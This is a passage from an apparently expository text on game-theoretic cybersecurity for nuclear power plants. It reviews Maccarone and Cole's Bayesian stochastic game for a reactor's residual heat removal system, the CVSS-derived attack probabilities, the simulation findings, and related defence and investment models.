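A defender who responds to intrusions rarely announces a policy, but the earlier example of adversarial risk analysis shows how doing so could help. The defender gets 0.62 in the equilibrium without commitment, and 1.56 by committing to monitor only 28 per cent of the time and isolate otherwise. Under that policy, no attacker gains by striking, not even one who values Hazard at 14.

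Commitment works only if attackers know about it. If they keep the beliefs assumed in the original example, a third of them strike whatever the policy is. The committed defender then gets 0.90, less than the 1.33 from always monitoring. Commitment is better than always monitoring if more than about 19 per cent of attackers know which of the two policies the defender is using.

Sometimes the order of moves makes no difference. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) models a defender who draws a new alarm threshold at random in each period and an attacker who acts without knowing the current one. The defender's cost is the attacker's payoff plus the cost of false alarms, which the attacker can't affect. Committing first therefore gains the defender nothing, because the two sides' interests are opposed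 in everything the attacker controls, as in a zero-sum game.

Where commitment does help, the defender has to keep to it. HBA would not keep to a policy, because it recalculates the best action every round. Once strikes had stopped, it would predict more probes and go back to monitoring. A defender could bind itself by building the policy into software that operators can't easily override.

The policy can also include reactions, such as isolating the network after two alerts. An attacker can discover such a rule only by triggering it or learning about it elsewhere, and may then exploit it. Sengupta and colleagues warn that if a system switches configuration whenever it detects a probe, an attacker can use probes to steer the system towards its weaker configurations.

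A defender who can't make a credible announcement may still build a reputation. If HBA's list includes an attacker who tracks how often the defender monitors, and the planning horizon is long enough, HBA can account for how isolating now will discourage later strikes. Reputation only works if the attacker stays long enough to notice, or if attackers share what they learn.

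## Building the full game for a nuclear power plant

In a 2021 doctoral dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, Maccarone built a game for nuclear power plants in which the state changes and the defender learns about an attacker whose type is fixed. That December, Maccarone and Cole presented the game and simulation results. They wanted to predict how an adversary might target a plant, measure the plant's security, and decide where to spend money on defence.

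### The system and its controls

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive decay continues. If a pipe breaks and cooling water escapes, the fuel can overheat. In such an accident, the residual heat removal (RHR) system maintains the water level by pumping water from the suppression pool, a large reserve near the reactor, through motor-driven valves to the reactor vessel.

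The 2020 version of the game had states but no attacker types. In it, Maccarone and colleagues gave the RHR system two programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that run the pumps and valves, and a network switch that connects them. Each side could make these choices:

| Part of the system | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The two controllers | Authentication on or off; wireless access on or off | Try to join; exploit the wireless connection |
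| The network switch | Authentication on or off; firewall on or off | Try to join; attack |
| Traffic on the network | Encryption on or off | Try to decrypt |

Maccarone and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, so they had to find 576 probabilities at once and allow for the possibility of more than one solution. The 2021 game also has four types of attacker, but its defender uses the HBA rule, which does not require an equilibrium.

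### Choosing four attackers

Maccarone and Cole chose the attacker types with Threat Agent Risk Assessment, a method from the chip maker Intel. It has four steps:

1. Measure the risk that each kind of attacker poses to the plant.
2. Keep those whose risk is higher than the plant can accept.
3. Work out their main objectives.
4. Identify the methods they are likely to use.

Four attackers came out as the greatest risks: the radical activist, the disgruntled employee, the government cyberwarrior and the terrorist.

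The results fit the definition of a type fairly well, since an attacker's objectives suggest payoffs and the likely methods suggest actions. But, like the threat profiles described earlier, the results don't include the probabilities of those actions, so Maccarone and Cole had to add a rule for how attackers choose among them.

The second step can cause trouble later because it removes attackers who fall just below the acceptable level of risk from the defender's list. The four types don't include a criminal gang, for example. Gangs may be a smaller risk to a reactor than to other industries, but a gang seeking a ransom could shut down a plant without sharing any of the four attackers' aims.

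### From losses to states

A plant can go wrong in too many ways for a game to include them all. Maccarone and Cole chose the game's states using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that starts with the losses to avoid and works back to their causes.

The analyst first lists the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. The analyst then models the control structure, showing which controller commands which equipment and what feedback it receives. The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes when it shouldn't or fails to come when it should. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action might happen. This safety method also works for security because an intruder could cause an unsafe control action, just as a faulty sensor or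 a tired operator could.

For the RHR system, the six losses are:

- loss of power generation
- environmental damage
- injury to personnel
- damage to public opinion
- major equipment damage
- core damage

The seven hazards are:

- loss of a flow path
- damage to the RHR pumps
- removal of water from the suppression pool
- a reactor trip, which is a rapid shutdown
- failure of the RHR system to start
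- inadequate flow
- cooling when the plant doesn't need it

Suppose an intruder takes over a controller and closes a valve during an accident. The intrusion is the loss scenario, closing the valve is the unsafe control action, inadequate flow is the hazard, and core damage is the possible loss. In the game, the intruder moves the system into a hacked state, then into a hazard state, and a loss ends the game.

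The game has 45 states, far fewer than a simple count would give. If an intruder could control any combination of the two controllers and the switch, and any combination of the seven hazards could be present, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states before counting any losses. STPA keeps the number down by including only what can lead to a loss, but this means the defender can't plan for a scenario the analyst missed.

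### From severity scores to probabilities

Even a game with 45 states needs many transition probabilities. In an example from the 2020 talk, each side has four actions in one state. If every state had that many, the game would have 45 × 16 = 720 combinations of state and joint action, each with its own probabilities for the next state. Attacks on reactors are too rare to provide enough data to estimate these probabilities.

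Maccarone and Cole estimated the probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating software flaws. They used its four measures of how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw:

- attack vector: whether the attacker can work from anywhere on the internet or must be nearby, logged in or physically present
- attack complexity: whether the attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control
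- privileges required: what access the attacker needs beforehand
- user interaction: whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file

Version 3.1 of the standard assigns a weight to each answer, then multiplies the four weights and a scaling constant. A flaw that anyone can exploit remotely with no special conditions has the weights 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, whose product is 0.47. For the hardest kind of flaw to exploit, the product of the weights is about 0.015.

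These products only rank the flaws. Nothing in the standard implies that an attempt on the easiest flaw fails 53 per cent of the time, and an analyst could just as reasonably rescale the products so that such an attempt always succeeds. For example, a flaw might require a local login with low privileges, but no special conditions and no help from a user. If its product, 0.22, is used as the probability of success, an attacker who tries once per round needs about 4.5 rounds on average to break in. Rescaling raises the probability to 0.47 and cuts the average by more than half, to 2.1 rounds.

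A CVSS score also describes only the flaw, without accounting for the attacker's skill, the plant's other defences or how long a round of the game lasts. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University evaluated 12 threat-modelling methods. It classed CVSS as a scoring method and noted that almost all the others are designed to detect potential threats.

There is still a case for using the scores. The game requires only the chance that an attempt succeeds, since the attacker's strategy already covers whether anyone makes the attempt. Ease of exploitation is relevant to that chance, and a consistent ranking is better than a guess for each flaw. A defender can put some trust in a result that depends only on which flaws are easier to exploit, but much less in a result given in hours or rounds.

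Maccarone knew of better sources. *Cybersecurity Experiment Design with Stochastic Game Theory* (Maccarone, 2019) describes a plan to get data on state transitions from SCEPTRE, a test platform that combines real, emulated and simulated equipment. The 2020 talk suggested checking the probabilities with capture-the-flag games, contests in which people try to break into a system. An organiser can count how often each attack works, although the contestants aren't spies or terrorists.

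### How the two sides choose

An attacker in the 2021 game wants to cause a hazard because hazards lead to losses that the attacker values. Attackers of different types value these losses differently, so they rank the hazards differently. At each step, the attacker either causes the best hazard within reach or pursues a better one by choosing among the available actions with calculated probabilities.

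Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an intruder can either damage a pump now, which is worth 5 to them, or try to take over the switch first and then cause a hazard worth 10. In each round, the attempt on the switch succeeds with probability 0.4, the defender evicts the intruder with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing changes. The intruder gets the switch before being evicted with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so trying for the switch is worth 6.7 on average, more than damaging the pump. If the chance of eviction were 0.5, trying for the switch would be worth only 4.4, and the intruder would damage the pump at once. A defender who gets better at evicting intruders may therefore face smaller hazards, but sooner.

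Under this rule, attackers respond to the state of the plant and their own preferences. An activist, for example, never acts like an employee to mislead the defender. The simulation therefore tests the defender's learning against attackers who aren't trying to prevent it.

The defender is uncertain about the attacker's type and about how much the attacker values one of the losses, and can use Bayesian learning to update its beliefs about both. If an attacker passes up a reachable hazard and works towards another, the defender can use that choice to revise its estimate of how much the attacker values each.

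The defender then picks an action with HBA. Maccarone and Cole found the exact calculation infeasible for this game, so they approximated it by sampling possible paths. The game ends when a loss occurs or time runs out, and each side's score is the total of its payoffs.

### What the simulation found

Maccarone and Cole measured availability (the share of time the system can operate), the time until a loss, and both players' total payoffs.

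| Attacker | Availability | Where this attacker stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Radical activist | 60.0% | Longest mean time to loss; highest median payoff for the defender; type among the two easiest to detect |
| Disgruntled employee | 62.3% | Type among the two easiest to detect |
| Government cyberwarrior | 62.0% | |
| Terrorist | 67.5% | Defender's best estimates of how much the attacker valued the uncertain loss |

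The spread of the attacker's own payoff also varied significantly from type to type.

The activist is the mildest opponent by two measures but the worst by availability. Differences in game length could explain this. Suppose one attacker causes a loss after 10 rounds, with the system out of action for 3 of them, and another causes a loss after 50 rounds, with the system out of action for 20. Availability is 70 per cent in the first game and 60 per cent in the second, although the second plant survived five times as long. An attacker who causes a loss quickly leaves little time for the system to be unavailable. The terrorist's 67.5 per cent is therefore no reason to worry less about terrorists, and a plant that measured security by availability alone could draw the wrong conclusion.

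Small differences in availability mean little here. If availability typically varied by 30 percentage points from one game to the next, reliably distinguishing 62.3 per cent from 62.0 per cent would take about 80,000 games against each type.

These results also only compare attackers with one another, so they don't show whether learning and planning improved the plant's security. Testing that would require running the same attackers against a simpler defender, such as one who leaves the firewall and encryption on permanently.

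### Why learning was inconsistent

The defender's estimates of how much attackers valued the uncertain loss were good in some games and poor in others. Maccarone and Cole give three reasons: the games were short, the attacker's later moves often added no new information, and the attacker's decisions were sometimes insensitive to that value.

The attackers' rankings of the six losses illustrate the third reason. The uncertain loss came first for the terrorist, tied for fourth for the cyberwarrior, tied for fifth for the activist and last for the employee. Only the terrorist cared enough about it for its exact value to change the ranking of the hazards.

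Suppose an attacker can either damage a pump, which is worth 6 to them, or cause a hazard that leads half the time to a loss whose value to the attacker the defender doesn't know. If the loss is worth either 4 or 20, the hazard is worth 2 or 10 on average, so the attacker's choice reveals which value is correct. If the loss is worth either 4 or 8, the hazard is worth 2 or 4 on average. The attacker then damages the pump in both cases, and the defender's estimate of the loss's value doesn't change.

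Insensitivity does little harm to the defender while the same hazards are within reach, because the defender can still predict the attacker's choice. Short games, like the running example, are a more serious problem because the plant may suffer a loss before the defender has learned enough.

The defender was best at recognising the activist and the employee, the two types that ranked the uncertain loss lowest, but it estimated the value of that loss best for the terrorist. A defender can therefore recognise an employee from a general pattern of behaviour without learning everything the employee wants.

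### What remains untested

Maccarone and Cole describe both the system and the adversaries as notional. They didn't test the method on a working plant or against people trying to break into one. The simulated attackers also came from the four types on the defender's list, so the results can't show how the defender would cope with a criminal gang, an imitator, or an employee working with an outsider.

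The game also assumed that the defender could see every state and action, because HBA requires it. Operators at a real plant might see only that a pump has stopped, and have to work out whether it broke or somebody stopped it. Galinkin and colleagues dropped the need for a full view when they extended Maccarone's work to other networks.

In *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats*, Smidts, Ray and colleagues (2019) explain that plants have set responses to equipment failures, so an attacker can disguise an attack as a failure and get operators to make things worse. In a project led by Ohio State University, they built a classifier that compares each component's behaviour with the predictions of a model of that component, then uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether the component is normal, failed or, if digital, compromised. The measuring equipment is separate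 from the plant's control system and hidden from it, to keep an intruder from falsifying its data.

Smidts and colleagues connected real control hardware to a full plant simulator and designed 19 attacks and 7 ordinary failures. They tuned the classifier on 11 of these events, and it correctly distinguished attacks from failures in all 15 of the others and found the right location in 14. With only 15 trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 82 per cent, and the team that tuned the classifier also designed all the events. But a classifier of this kind could supply some of the state information that HBA assumes is available.

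### Nuclear games without types

Before building the SBG, Maccarone, Cole and colleagues tried a single-move game in *A game-theoretic approach to defending nuclear systems from stuxnet-type attacks* (2019). Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010. In the game, the attacker chooses a cyber attack, a physical attack, both or neither, and the defender chooses to reinforce the cyber side, the physical side, both or neither. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker's expected payoff is zero and the defender's expected loss equals the cost of full reinforcement.

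A smaller version explains this pattern. Suppose reinforcement costs 2 and stops any attack, an attack costs 1, and a successful attack gains the attacker 5 and costs the defender 10. In equilibrium the defender reinforces 80 per cent of the time, so an attack has an average payoff of 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0. The attacker attacks 20 per cent of the time, so a defender who doesn't reinforce loses 2 on average, which equals the cost of reinforcing.

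If a successful attack were worth 10 to the attacker instead of 5, the defender would have to reinforce 90 per cent of the time, but attacks would be no more frequent. So the right level of defence depends on the attacker's motives. In the one-move game, the defender must know these in advance, whereas an SBG lets the defender list several possible motives and learn which applies. The one-move game also has no state in which the attacker is halfway in, so it can't help an operator who has just found an intruder. However, an analyst can solve the one-move game exactly and explain every number in the answer.

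In the abstract for the 2020 talk, Maccarone and colleagues proposed a way for a plant to use such a game to set a security standard. The plant would find the equilibrium, calculate the probability of an undesirable outcome, and strengthen the defence until that probability fell below a chosen limit. The researchers demonstrated this on a simplified pressurizer, the component that controls pressure in many reactors. In the small example above, a successful attack has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the plant's limit were 0.01, lowering the cost of reinforcement from 2 to 0.5 would meet it, because the attacker would then attack only 5 per cent of the time.

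Other nuclear models have states but no attacker types. The Ohio State project modelled the digital feedwater control system, in which a main and a backup computer run a pump and two valves that supply water to make steam. The game has 16 states, and both sides know everything about it, including each other's payoffs. One version has no fixed end. *Finite-horizon semi-Markov game for time-sensitive attack response and probabilistic risk assessment* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents the other, a semi-Markov game with a time limit. The time the system spends in each state can vary, which matters to an operator who has to respond before the water runs low.

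The payoffs in these games come from probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's usual way of estimating how likely failures are to lead to an accident. This gives the value of each state a firmer basis than an analyst's guess.

Leaving out types also makes the solution easier to use. Engineers can calculate one equilibrium policy for each state before an attack. The project built a prototype control room display with one panel to show whether an event is an attack and another to guide the response. But the operator gets the same advice whether an employee or a terrorist has taken over the backup computer.

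Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Cyber Attack Response in Nuclear Power Plants*, argue that building such games by hand is cumbersome and may not be feasible for a large number of complex attacks. They had programmes learn a Stackelberg equilibrium for the feedwater system by trial and error in simulation, since learning during a real attack would be dangerous. They also considered the case where the attacker moves first, such as an insider who has laid traps beforehand.

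The order of moves can greatly affect the defender's payoff. In an example from Vaddi and colleagues' paper, where each side has three actions, the defender gets 3.5 by moving first but −2.25 if the attacker moves first. The attacker gains little from moving first, getting −3.61 instead of −3.67. A disgruntled employee might move first where an outsider would move second, but a model with only one kind of attacker has to assume the same order for everyone. Vaddi and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, and leave the more realistic case to future research.

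### An investment game with types but no states

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Games for Optimal Cybersecurity Investment with Incomplete Information on the Attacker*, do the reverse: they keep the types and drop the states. A defender decides how much to spend on protecting one piece of equipment. The attacker has either high or low capability, knows which, and decides how much effort to make. If the defender invests $a_1$ and an attacker of type $\theta$ makes an effort $\sigma_\theta$, the attack succeeds with probability

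$$v = \frac{\sigma_\theta}{\alpha_\theta\,(a_1 + \sigma_\theta + \beta)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the protection already in place, and a smaller $\alpha_\theta$ means a more capable attacker. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses $C$ and the attacker gains $C$.

Capability therefore affects the chance of success directly, whereas an SBG can represent it only through different actions.

Each side invests until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. Solving these conditions together gives the defender's investment:

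$$a_1 = \frac14\Big(\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sqrt{C/\alpha_\theta}\Big)^2 - \beta$$

Zhao and colleagues set $C$ at $1,000, $\beta$ at $5, $\alpha$ at 5 for the capable attacker and 10 for the other, and the probability of the capable type at 0.6. The defender then invests about $34, the capable attacker $49 and the less capable one $23. Their attacks succeed with probabilities of about 11 and 4 per cent. Changing the prior has these effects:

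| Probability of the capable type | Defender's investment | Effort if capable | Effort if less capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $46 | $25 |
| 0.6 | $34 | $49 | $23 |
| 1 | $45 | $50 | $21 |

If the defender expects a capable attacker, a less capable one puts in less effort. Zhao and colleagues call this deterrence. It depends on the attacker knowing what the defender believes. The model assumes the attacker does know this, and that everything else except the attacker's type is common knowledge.

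The formula also implies that the defender should invest nothing if a successful attack would cost less than about $128 (Zhao and colleagues put the figure at about $120 from their graph). Both types attack whenever the loss is above $50. An optimal defender may therefore add no protection to some equipment, even knowing that somebody will attack it.

A wrong prior does little harm in this example. A defender who is certain that the attacker is less capable, but faces a capable one, invests $20 instead of $45. The total of expected loss and investment is then $149 instead of $145. The opposite mistake also adds about $4, raising the total from $70 to $74. The defender can invest any amount, which avoids the sharp switches between two actions that made beliefs so important in the running example.

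The model does not represent time, so it suits someone setting an annual budget better than an operator with an intruder already in the network.

### Work since 2023

Some later work addresses the game's inputs. *Advanced Reactor Cyber Analysis and Development Environment (ARCADE) for University Research* (Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents open-source tools that emulate a plant's computer network and can connect it to a model of the reactor's physics. With them, an analyst could try an attack many times, count how often it works, and see what it does to the water level. The results would be much better evidence for a transition probability than a severity score is, although they would still depend on who carried out the attacks.

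Other work applies security analysis to reactors that are still being designed, when it is cheaper to remove a dangerous state than to defend it. Maccarone, Hahn and Rowland (2023) analyse advanced reactors in *System-Level Design Analysis for Advanced Reactor Cybersecurity*. In *FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project*, Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues (2025) explore how to combine the process analysis behind the 45 states with cyber-informed engineering for a very small reactor. Cyber-informed engineering builds protection against attacks into a design from the start.

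*Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment and game theory for cyber security risk analysis* (2026) describes a framework that simulates how a plant changes under random failures, operators' actions and attacks. At each decision point, the operator and the attacker play a simultaneous game. The payoffs come from a simplified physical model of the plant. The case study covers digital components on the steam side of a pressurised water reactor. The states and payoffs have a stronger physical basis than those in the 2021 game. However, the strategies come from a mixed Nash equilibrium with one set of attacker actions, so the framework doesn't replace the four attacker types or the defender's attempts to tell them apart.
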